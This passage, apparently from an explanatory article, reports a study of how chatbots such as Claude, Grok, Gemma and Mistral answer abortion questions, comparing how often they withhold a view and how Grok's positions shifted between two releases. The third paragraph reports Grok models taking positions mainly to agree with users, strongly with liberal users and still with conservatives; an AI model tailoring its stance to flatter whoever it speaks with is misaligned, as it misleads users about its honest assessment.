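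Claude withheld a view in 92% of its answers on abortion, as such training should make it do. The instructions in Anthropic's own app probably don't explain the result, because Timoneda reached Claude through the API, which doesn't add them. But Gemma, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral also withheld a view in most of their answers, and each could have come to do so in another way. Measuring how much the traits contribute would require comparing Claude with a copy trained without them.

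Preference training probably doesn't produce the same level of neutrality in every assistant, since the results on the same abortion questions ranged from 7% to 100%. Written policies, training data, system prompts and raters' politics are plausible reasons for the differences. The companies also start from different base models, so comparing their assistants can't show how much of the difference comes from any one stage.

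Comparing two releases from one company removes some of these differences. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers until the user had pressed it twice. After that, it took positions mainly with liberal users, and it agreed with them strongly. Grok 4.3 gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position on the first question, but its answers to them slightly favored restricting abortion on average, and it still agreed with conservatives.

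If refusals count as 5, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a single bias score would have hidden most of the change. Its direction matches Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, mentions that wish in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.
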